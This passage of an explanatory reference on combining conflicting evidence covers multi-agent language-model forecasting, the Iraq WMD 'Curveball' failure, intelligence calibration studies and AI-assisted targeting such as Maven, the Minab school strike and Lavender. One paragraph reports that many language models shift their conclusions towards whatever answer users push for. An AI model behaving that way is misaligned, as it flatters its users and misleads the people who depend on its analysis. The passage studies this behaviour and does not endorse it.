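The division removes the extra copies of the shared evidence, which each agent has already included in its own odds.

Suppose three agents judge whether a machine is faulty, starting from even odds. All of them see the same inspection report, which is right 75% of the time and indicates a fault. Each also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three sensors indicate no fault. Each agent correctly multiplies odds of 3 from the inspection by 3/7 from its sensor, which gives odds of 9/7, or a 56% probability, so all three agree that a fault is more likely than not. Averaging their probabilities gives 56%, and multiplying their odds gives 68%. But the shared inspection should count only once, so the correct odds are (9/7)³/3² = 0.24, or a 19% probability of a fault.

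In Chu and Shen's test of this kind, the formula recovered the exact posterior for all 32 patterns of readings with two Qwen models. The formula requires that every agent report its probability accurately and that someone know what the shared evidence alone would imply.

In other cases no formula can help, because the probabilities do not contain the necessary information. Suppose one agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the customer received. If both types are equally common, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that they match. The agents cannot learn whether the connectors match by combining these reports, but they can by telling each other the types. Similarly, one analyst might know the number plate of a truck outside a building while another has a list of army number plates. Neither fact alone need change the probability that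 the building is military, but checking the plate against the list might.

The loss can be measured as

information lost = H(outcome | probabilities) − H(outcome | evidence)

where H is the uncertainty that remains once the agents have shared their probabilities or their full evidence, along with anything they all knew. For the connectors, one bit of uncertainty remains after exchanging probabilities and none after exchanging the facts, so the loss is one bit. Extremizing cannot recover it, since raising odds of 1 to any power still gives 1.

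A harder version of the task added capacity and temperature requirements. One agent knew what the customer needed, and the other knew the product's specifications. Using the formula to combine their exact probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. Forwarding the specifications to a final model gave the right answer in all 60. Under the task's rules, 46 of the 64 possible combinations are incompatible, so always answering "incompatible" would have been right about as often as the combined probabilities.

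When the agents discussed the specifications, they gave 50 correct answers with the smaller Qwen model and 53 with the larger one. In every error, at least one necessary fact was missing from the messages, and the same model answered correctly when it had all the facts. The messages had to be very short, and the first agent was told to send at most two facts when it had three relevant ones. These errors therefore came from the limit on messages and do not show that discussion is itself harmful.

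A model that receives all the facts may still fail to use them. When the larger Qwen model had to look up one of 1,024 entries in a compressed table, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 when it was allowed to reason for longer.

### When more agents help

The best case for using several agents is that each can contribute different evidence. Li and colleagues tested this on 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents collected before the outcome was known. Their system, InfoDelphi, gives half the documents to all three agents and divides the rest among them. The agents make forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. A formula then averages the log-odds, giving more weight to forecasts further from 50%. The main results with GPT-5.4-mini were:

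| Method | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, answering directly | 0.201 | 66.7% |
| Ordinary debate, same documents for all | 0.202 | 73.9% |
| InfoDelphi, same documents for all | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| InfoDelphi, divided documents, no discussion | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| InfoDelphi, divided documents, forecasts exchanged without reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| InfoDelphi, divided documents and reasons exchanged | 0.178 | 77.9% |

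The full system was 4 percentage points more accurate than ordinary debate, and its Brier score was 12% lower. Agents that exchanged forecasts without reasons did no better than agents that did not communicate, as one would expect if forecasts alone lack the information other agents need.

The benefit of dividing the documents is less certain. Over three runs, the full system's Brier score averaged 0.189 (standard deviation 0.009), close to the 0.193 it scored in a single run when every agent had the same documents. There is firmer evidence that exchanging reasons helps. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger model, discussion lowered the average Brier score over three runs from 0.184 to 0.163. But these scores do not separate gains in calibration from gains in discrimination.

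Combining different models can also help, as it did in the learned pools of language models' forecasts described earlier. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the pooled forecasts of a varied set of models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a human crowd. When Li and colleagues tried that method on their own questions, its Brier score was 0.245, worse than one agent answering directly. But they used GPT-5.4-mini for their main comparisons, which may have removed the variety of models that the original method relied on.

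## What does the record of intelligence analysis show about confidence?

Intelligence agencies merged conflicting reports long before software did, and their best-documented failure concerns Iraq. In October 2002 the US agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stocks of them and no sign of the truck-mounted factories that had supposedly been making them. The presidential WMD Commission's 2005 *Case Study* of Iraq explains how the agencies went wrong, in enough detail to distinguish double counting and mishandled conflicts in the evidence from other errors.

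### A hundred reports from one man

The judgment about mobile factories rested mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer with the codename Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Department, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Three other people each supplied one report about the factories. The official estimate attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources".

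None of the three sources provided solid support. The Defense Department issued a notice in May 2002 that one was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it, and by July analysts were using the report again. Another took back the story after the war. The third also proved problematic, though the details are classified.

Repetition could not make up for this, because a single source can raise the odds only so far. Suppose the source has a probability f of being a fabricator, who would describe the factories whether or not they existed, while an honest witness would describe them only if they did. The reports then have a probability of 1 if the factories exist and f if they do not, so their likelihood ratio is 1/f. If f is 20%, Curveball's reports could multiply the odds by at most 5, however many there were. Even odds would become 83%. Reaching 95% would require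 an f of about 5%, for a man whom US intelligence officers had not been able to question about his story.

Detail in a source's report justifies more confidence only if a fabricator could not have supplied it. A CIA weapons analyst defended Curveball's reports as detailed, technically accurate and confirmed by another source. A colleague from the agency's operations side replied that the confirmed details showed only that Curveball had been to the place he described, and that some of his knowledge could have come from published material. If so, a lying engineer could have given the same details as an honest one, so the details had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

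The CIA's specialists knew how much of the evidence came from Curveball, and the double counting happened mostly among the people who read their conclusions. One CIA division chief heard from the foreign intelligence service that Curveball might be a fabricator, but thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed other sources supported the case. The commission also found that frequent items in the president's daily briefing seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from one source. Analysts had a similar problem with the CIA's raw reports, which usually did not show whether a series came from one person or several.

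Curveball's reports on biological weapons also affected the judgment about chemical weapons. Analysts had been moving towards the view that Iraq had few chemical weapons, but the reports led them to reverse course. The inference was reasonable, since a country that hides one kind of weapon may well hide another, but it has to account for the uncertainty about the biological weapons. If analysts are 70% sure of the biological weapons, and think chemical weapons are 90% likely if the biological ones exist and 30% likely if they do not, the probability of chemical weapons is 72%. An analyst who treats the biological weapons as settled will say 90%, an error the commission calls "layering". Anyone who then uses the chemical judgment to support the biological one counts Curveball's evidence twice.

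### Evidence that could only confirm

Satellite images from 2001 showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trucks used. Analysts set this evidence aside because it did not fit the rest of his account, and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites.

Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so the idea was not absurd, but relying on it should have made Curveball's story less probable. Suppose Iraq would disguise one real site in 20 this way, and half of all invented stories would conflict with the images this badly. The wall then has a likelihood ratio of 1/10, which lowers the story's probability from 83% to 33%. By explaining the wall away, the analysts in effect gave it a ratio of 1.

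The CIA said in a memorandum that years of fruitless searches by United Nations inspectors showed the factories were "well hidden". But a search is certain to find nothing if there are no factories and may find them if there are, so a failed search can never make the factories more probable. At best, it leaves the probability unchanged for someone convinced that Iraq could hide anything.

Other errors, which involved neither double counting nor conflict, came from failures to assess a source's reliability or to communicate it. No fusion rule can correct for these failures. The Defense Department's human intelligence service did not try to check Curveball, because it saw itself only as a conduit for his reports. The estimate called him "credible", by which the agencies apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but a lay reader would have thought it meant he was trustworthy.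 Serious doubts about him within the CIA never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who presented his claims to the United Nations in February 2003.

Analysts also did not consider the true explanation, which was that Saddam Hussein had destroyed the weapons after the 1991 Gulf War but went on obstructing inspectors, partly to look strong. If they had, obstruction would have been much weaker evidence of weapons, because a government without any might obstruct inspectors too. The WMD Commission doubts that this would have changed the outcome, since the experts on Iraqi politics did not believe Saddam would act this way.

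### Canadian analysts who were too cautious

Mandel and Barnes (2014) reported very different results in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. They scored forecasts by the 15 Canadian government analysts responsible for the Middle East and Africa. From March 2005 to December 2011, the analysts gave numerical probabilities for forecasts in the internal versions of their reports, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The reports contained 3,881 judgments, including 2,315 unconditional forecasts, of which 1,943 had numerical probabilities. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 of these after removing forecasts with unclear outcomes and a few others. Outside experts determined what had happened.

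The analysts' probabilities were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074 (0.016 for miscalibration, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.240 for uncertainty). Most of the miscalibration was underconfidence, and the stated probabilities typically differed from how often the events happened by about 13 percentage points. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study by the same researchers, found the same pattern in 2,013 forecasts made in words such as "likely".

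Mandel and Barnes reduced the typical gap to about 4 points by raising the odds to the power 2.2, which turns 75% into 92%. The same kind of extremizing helped pooled forecasts in the tournaments. They chose the exponent using the same forecasts they tested it on, so new forecasts would probably improve less. A version restricted to the unit's own scale worked nearly as well, but it turned every 90% into 100%. That would be dangerous in a fusion system, because no later evidence could lower a wrong 100%, just as none could raise the zeros in Zadeh's example.

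About a fifth of the numbered forecasts had ambiguous outcomes. When Mandel and Barnes included these, scoring them as one-quarter, half or three-quarters true, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. But a forecast scored as half true adds at most 0.25 to the total before averaging, while a confident forecast that proves false can add up to 1. This check therefore can't rule out overconfidence among the vaguer forecasts.

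### Why both records can be true

A commission investigated the Iraq estimate because it was wrong. A single failure like this is little evidence of how often analysts fail, though it can reveal faults in how they work. Even the Canadian record includes about 90 forecasts on the wrong side of 50%, and an investigation of only the worst of them would also give a bleak picture. The wrong judgments on Iraq's different weapons were not separate failures either, since one contributed to another.

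The two records also cover different kinds of question. A claim that a country already has certain weapons is not a forecast, so the Canadian study would have left it out. The study also needed outcomes that outsiders could establish, which favours elections and wars over things a government is hiding. Good calibration on forecasts of public events is weak evidence of good calibration on judgments about hidden weapons.

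Harder questions usually produce more overconfidence, as they did for the language models described earlier, but the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability made them cautious, because they had to defend each forecast to managers and sceptical readers. American analysts were also accountable, but in 2002 they leaned towards the worst case because they had underestimated Iraq's weapons before 1991 and knew that US troops might soon face whatever Iraq had. Accountability probably makes people avoid whichever error they expect to be blamed for, and that error can lie in either direction.

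Other records are mixed. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) summarises two small studies of American analysts. In one, 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first and improved over time. In the other, 99 forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Friedman also surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries, who made over 60,000 estimates. Statements they gave a 90% probability were true only 57% of the time, and 68% of the officials would have had a better Brier score by answering "50%" to everything.

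These were quick answers to survey questions, not finished analysis. Measured calibration also depends on which questions the researcher picks, and a set with many surprising answers will make almost anyone look overconfident. But officials rely on quick judgment when time is short, and the contrast with the Canadian reports suggests that drafting, review and specialist knowledge remove much of the overconfidence.

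### Grading sources and comparing hypotheses

Agencies had remedies for these problems well before 2002. The Admiralty scale, which NATO countries use in various versions, gives each report a letter and a number. The letter grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source nobody can yet judge. The number grades the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information nobody can yet judge. An improbable report from a usually reliable source might get B5.

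The two grades are useful only if people assign them separately. In *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (1968), Baker, McKendry and Mace examined reports from a US Army exercise and found that the letter and number usually matched, as in B2 or C3, in which case the second grade adds little. The scale also doesn't record whether one report depends on another, so a copied report can get a 1 because the original "confirms" it.

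The number can also lead analysts to count their prior beliefs twice, because it partly reflects how well a report fits what they already believe. Suppose the prior odds are 4 to 1 and the correct likelihood ratio for a report is 2, which makes the odds 8 to 1. If analysts raise the ratio to 4 because the report fits their expectations, the odds become 16 to 1. The commission found something similar with Curveball, whose stories gained weight because they matched what analysts already thought. Software can add another error if it converts the letters into a falling series of scores, because F means "unknown", not "worse than E".

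The CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that confirms their view. Analysts list every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. For Iraq, the method might have led analysts to list "no weapons, but obstruction" and see that most of the evidence fitted it.

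In its simplest form, though, the method counts items of evidence without weighing them. In the first example in this reference, the image and the intercepted call count against "civilian" and the "school" entry counts against "military", so the method favours "military" by two to one. That answer is right if the entry is old, when the probability of "military" is 67%, but wrong if the entry is fresh, when it is 25%. Copies of an item also add marks against a hypothesis, just as they add votes.

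In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), analysts who had just learned the method were slightly less accurate on a probability task than colleagues who used no set method. However, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts cut the error by 61%. The study used only one artificial task, so it doesn't show that the method never helps. The method may be better at revealing neglected hypotheses than at assigning probabilities to them.

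### Likelihood and confidence

The Iraq failure led to new rules. According to the National Intelligence University, a 2004 law required reviews of how well US intelligence products express uncertainty, and a 2007 directive, number 203, told analysts to state their confidence and explain the basis for it. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It also standardises the words for probability, which *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026) lists as follows:

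| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The ranges assigned to standard probability words are too wide for combining reports precisely. If the prior odds are even, two independent reports of "likely" could together justify any probability from 60% to 94%. Standard words don't prevent overconfidence either. When Friedman had some officials answer in these words instead of percentages, they were about as biased as the officials who gave percentages.

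Directive 203 separates likelihood from confidence and forbids analysts to put both in one sentence. Likelihood is the probability that a judgment is true, and confidence is how sound the basis for that probability is. Suppose one building has a 70% probability of being military because 700 of 1,000 similar buildings were, and another has the same probability because of an informant whom nobody has checked. If checking the informant would raise the second figure to 95% two times in three and lower it to 20% otherwise, the average is still 70%. A commander who must decide immediately should therefore treat the buildings alike. But if the decision can wait, checking the informant could settle the second case, while the commander would learn almost nothing about the first building by examining another similar one.

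Software that merges likelihood and confidence into one score loses the distinction between them. If it multiplies them, a 95% likelihood that a building is military, held with 50% confidence, becomes 47.5%. A well-supported judgment that the building is slightly more likely to be civilian would get the same score. Multiplication also moves every weakly supported judgment towards zero, when weak evidence should leave a judgment near its prior. If 90% of the buildings in a district are military, a poor source reporting that one of them is military should leave the probability at about 90%. A better design stores the probability, the evidence behind it and how far the probability would move if a key source proved false. The 2002 estimate, by contrast, stated as fact that Iraq had the weapons and attached "high confidence" without giving a probability. The WMD Commission found that such confidence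 levels were poorly explained.

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite their sources, describe what affects each one's quality, and summarise which sources matter most to the conclusion. Had the Iraq estimate followed these rules, its readers would have seen that nearly all its information about mobile factories came from one man. The rules help only if someone enforces them and the source descriptions are accurate. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* reports a finding by Marcoci and colleagues that it took at least three raters to judge reliably whether a product met the US standards.

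Feedback has a better record in tests. Friedman showed a randomly chosen half of the participants in some groups how overconfident earlier officials had been. After about two minutes of reading, they had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. That is a real gain, but answering "50%" throughout would have scored better. The same warning could worsen the judgments of analysts like the Canadians, who were already too cautious. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock make this objection to US training, which warns about overconfidence but barely covers underconfidence. An agency has to know whether its own analysts are overconfident or underconfident before it corrects them, and most agencies do not keep the scores that would show this.

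### Language models as analysts

Tests of language models on intelligence analysis have so far measured the quality of writing and reasoning more than calibration. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes a comparison of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with human analysts on ODNI's rating scale. The models did best on clear argument and on considering alternatives. They struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty and separate facts from assumptions, and the Iraq estimate failed in the same areas. A fluent report with those weaknesses may be more persuasive than it should be, and *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative.

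Models also vary in how they use probability words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that all the models it tested ranked the words in the right order, but that "possible" had no stable meaning. A few models did no better than chance at converting words into numbers and back again. If one model in a system writes "likely" and another converts it into a number, the confidence can therefore change without any new evidence.

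*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested something closer to what happened in 2002, comparing the conclusions 14 models drew from data under neutral conditions with those they drew under pressure towards a particular answer. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed. An agency that chose a model by its score on ordinary benchmarks could therefore get one that favours whatever its users already believe.

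*Before the Action* (2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases, with and without a set of 12 analytic techniques that included Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. In its main evaluation, another model compares the hypotheses these models propose, which does not test whether their probabilities are calibrated. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found no paper that measured whether AI support makes decisions more accurate or better calibrated.

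## How was conflicting evidence handled in AI-assisted targeting?

Militaries use software to merge imagery, intercepts, databases and human reports when they choose targets. The best-known system is the US military's Maven. The most instructive case is a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, although Maven's role in it is still disputed.

### What Maven merges

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that trains algorithms to detect people, vehicles and buildings in video and satellite images. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is the platform on which officers see those detections alongside other evidence. Its feeds include drones, radar, satellites and text, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that language models such as Anthropic's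 Claude scan and summarise documents for the platform. The platform can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend munitions. In *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Airwars cites a former head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, as saying that Maven can make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

These accounts describe the system's inputs and outputs, but not how it weighs one source against another. More is public about a related Palantir tool that looks for civilian sites near a proposed target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the tool searches within a distance of the target set by the user and always includes the No Strike List, a worldwide list of certain civilian sites. The user also chooses the other data sources and how often to run the check.

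A search that finds no school at a site is stronger evidence when the data are more complete. If the data include 95% of schools, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1/20 for "school". If they include only half, the ratio is 1/2. The magazine notes that the No Strike List can be out of date. If its compilers relied on the same records that label a building as military, the building's absence from the list adds no evidence.

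### The strike on Minab

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the first hours of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The school was next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base that was also under attack.

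US officials have said little on the record, and the military has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. President Trump first blamed Iran, as Hürriyet Daily News reported, but told Fox News in July that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces could have caused the incident. The detailed account comes from journalists' anonymous sources, some of whom knew the preliminary findings of a military inquiry.

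Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the database of potential targets, still listed the school building as military. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that the inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might explain the mistake. Several accounts say the database listed the building as a naval facility, but one person told the Washington Post that the database listed it as a factory, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

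An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. US Senator Kaine complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target (Kaine, 2026).

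CNN reported on 7 July that senior officers had also received warnings shortly before the war that the intelligence on some Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*). Commanders approved the strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

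These accounts are not all independent. The New Arab, Pearls and Irritations and Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* all repeat CNN's story without adding to it. Kaine's letter relies on "public reporting" for the analyst's concerns in 2019. The separate surveillance tool that CNN says picked up the changes may be the one the Los Angeles Times described. The whole reconstruction may therefore rest on a small group of officials, some of whom may have spoken to more than one newspaper. A US official who defended the military's handling of the inquiry also gave the reconstruction some support, telling Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

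The inquiry's report could settle much of this, but the Pentagon has not published it. CENTCOM received the investigating general's findings in April. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. By early December there was still no sign of its release.

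As of early July, the Pentagon had also not asked for the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the imagery and other intelligence about a strike. Cohen's sources called this omission unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. The US official replied that the inquiry was supposed to replace that stage, because the investigators had to be independent of any agency with a role in the strike. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the DIA from judging its own database, but it doesn't justify withholding the inquiry's results.

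### Was AI to blame?

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed people rather than AI. They said the compound would have been on a list of fixed targets the military had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. By their account, human analysts missed the changes in the satellite images, missed public information about the school, or failed to add it to the database. Reuters found the school even in Iranian business listings.

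Other accounts describe a larger role for AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary CENTCOM assessment that the school was on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision, though it calls human error the most likely cause. The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's September reporting connects the strike to problems in updating and sharing intelligence at a time when the military increasingly relies on AI to identify and assess targets, but does not claim that AI chose the school.

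The two readings concern different stages and could both be right. People let the database entry go out of date long before the war. AI could still have moved the building from an old list onto the first day's list, or produced targets faster than officers could check them. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that CENTCOM counted 1,000 targets hit that day. But the matching totals do not show that the targets hit were the ones Claude suggested, and there is no public evidence that Claude suggested the school.

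Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. An AI system might well have found the school if it had searched the web or compared old and new images, but it would have repeated the mistake if it had accepted the DIA's label as authoritative. The public evidence best supports Lawfare's view that the fault lay in the military's process for selecting targets, whether or not that process included AI.

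Even the military may not know which strikes involved AI. In February 2024 a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior CENTCOM official had said that Maven's algorithms helped identify targets for that night's strikes. When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" of AI in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official had described. If nobody records when AI is used, finding no indication of it is not evidence that it wasn't used.

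### Contrary evidence that never arrived

A fusion system can detect a conflict only if both reports reach it. In Minab, the database entry and the analyst's note contradicted each other for about seven years, but they were in separate systems.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the note could have changed the estimate that the building was still military. Suppose a database entry has a 97% chance of being right when an analyst writes it, and 2% of military buildings pass into civilian use each year. After ten years, the probability that the building is still military is 0.97 × 0.98¹⁰, or 79%. Suppose also that analysts write a note like the one from 2019 about 60% of converted buildings and, by mistake, about 2% of buildings still in military use. Such a note is then 30 times as likely for a converted building as for one still in military use, so it lowers the probability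 to 11%.

Without the note, no combination rule can get from 79% to 11%. Dempster's rule and PCR5 differ only in how they treat contradictory reports, and with only one report, any measure of conflict would be zero.

That 79% would still be calibrated across all the ten-year-old entries for which the system has no other information. The missing note makes the system worse at telling one building from another, but doesn't by itself make it overconfident.

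The system will be overconfident if it treats a building's entry as more recent than it is, which can happen when reviewers repeatedly revalidate the entry. A reviewer who only rereads the old record will approve it whether or not the building has changed, so the review has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence that the entry is still correct. But if the system treats the entry as one year old because somebody reviewed it last year, it will calculate a 95% probability that the entry is correct. Among 1,000 such entries, a commander would expect about 50 errors, but there would be about 210.

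The date of the newest image can mislead in the same way. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that the school's outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. If these accounts are right, the age of the pictures does not explain the mistake. The label was older than the pictures, and either nobody re-examined the pictures or whoever did missed the change. A database should therefore record when someone last used fresh evidence to judge what a building is, as well as when a satellite last photographed it.

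A system that lacks the decisive report can still show how old its evidence is and how few sources support it. For this building, it might have displayed "one source, no independent check for ten years". According to CNN, the military's databases did show warnings about the age of the evidence, and commanders went ahead anyway. A more informative warning might have changed that decision, but a better fusion rule would not have. A warning that appears on most targets does not help officers decide which to check first. A probability for each target would help them more, especially with a note of which targets are close to homes or schools.

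### What remains unknown about confidence

Nobody has said publicly whether Maven gave a probability that this building was military. If it did, outsiders do not know whether the figure came from the DIA's label alone, whether it fell as the entry aged, or whether the officers who approved the strike saw it. Members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target, but they had not received an official explanation when Military Times covered their questions. We therefore cannot say whether Maven was overconfident about the school or simply passed on the label without estimating any confidence.

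The published accuracy figures seem to measure how well Maven's algorithms recognise objects in images. Airwars reports that accuracy can drop below 30% in desert terrain, where weather can abruptly change the landscape, and that snow, dense foliage and decoys also hinder the system. These figures do not show how reliable a judgment is after the platform merges image detections with other sources. They also do not show whether the algorithms were overconfident, which would require comparing their accuracy with the confidence they assigned to their detections.

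### What CENTCOM changed

After the strike, CENTCOM worked with Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven to make dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and strengthened the review of planned targets before a strike.

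These changes directly address the failure in Minab. Business listings and recent images would have contradicted the database entry, and the system could have flagged the conflict. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so the same wrong label can return on the next list unless a person updates the entry. Officers also have to act on the flags, and they reportedly did not act on the earlier warnings.

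The additions could also produce evidence that is not independent. Online directories copy from one another, so five listings of a school may be only one piece of evidence. If a language model receives the label "naval facility" before it interprets a blurred image, its interpretation is not independent of the label. The Pentagon has published no test showing how often the revised system catches outdated entries or wrongly marks military sites as civilian.

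### Did Maven's arrival in Somalia change civilian harm?

Shabibi's study, which Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, looked at an earlier use of the technology. Maven's computer vision reached Somalia in December 2017. Airwars compared alleged US strikes in the two years before with those in the two years after. The table uses the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which follow from them:

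| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the rise in deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence of a real change, because with so few strikes, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about a quarter of the time.

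Other changes at about the same time could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Maven could also have increased both strikes and harm, since one of its aims was to find more targets. Separating the causes would require comparing strikes with and without AI under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi acknowledges in The Intercept that significant conclusions about AI's role are almost impossible to draw.

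The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions there have killed 91 to 167 civilians over the whole campaign, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. Airwars rates a report as "fair" if two or more credible sources support it, but two local news sites may rely on the same witness. This uncertainty would affect the comparison only if reporting got better or worse after 2017.

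Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but the data do not show that it increased harm either. The study concerns software that detected objects in drone footage, so it cannot show how well the later platform merges conflicting reports.

### The 90% figure for Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one stage it identified 37,000 potential targets. Abraham's sources said intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found it 90% accurate in identifying links to Hamas. The army then approved its widespread use.

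The sample of 300 people was large enough for a rough estimate, with a sampling error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. If the 10% figure held for all 37,000, about 3,700 would have had no link to Hamas. But a link to Hamas does not make someone a fighter, so the figure does not show how many of the 37,000 were lawful targets.

The result also depends on how the staff determined who had links to Hamas. If they reread the same intercepts that Lavender had used, they would have repeated some of its errors. If only 80% of the selected people had such links and the staff wrongly confirmed half of the rest, the check would still have shown 90% accuracy.

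An average accuracy of 90% does not show that Lavender's individual ratings were calibrated. The average could combine 98% accuracy for people with the highest ratings and 60% for those just above the cut-off. If officers later lowered the cut-off to get more targets, they would be adding people from the least reliable end of the ratings, and the 90% average would no longer apply.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that human analysts make the final decisions. But one intelligence source who reviewed targets said he spent 20 seconds on each and added nothing but "a stamp of approval". Cross-referencing intelligence sources is evidence fusion whether or not the software counts as AI, and the military has published no record of how often the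 results were right.

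## How can a fusion system be tested against a known answer?

A fusion system that is calibrated on average can still be overconfident when its sources conflict. Suppose a system makes 1,000 judgments, all with a stated confidence of 90%. In 900 of them the sources agree, and the system is right 846 times, or 94%. In the other 100 the sources conflict, and it is right only 54 times. Overall it is right 900 times out of 1,000, which matches its stated confidence of 90%.

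Let w be the share of cases with conflict, and measure error as accuracy minus stated confidence. Overall calibration requires only that

w × (error when sources conflict) + (1 − w) × (error when they agree) = 0

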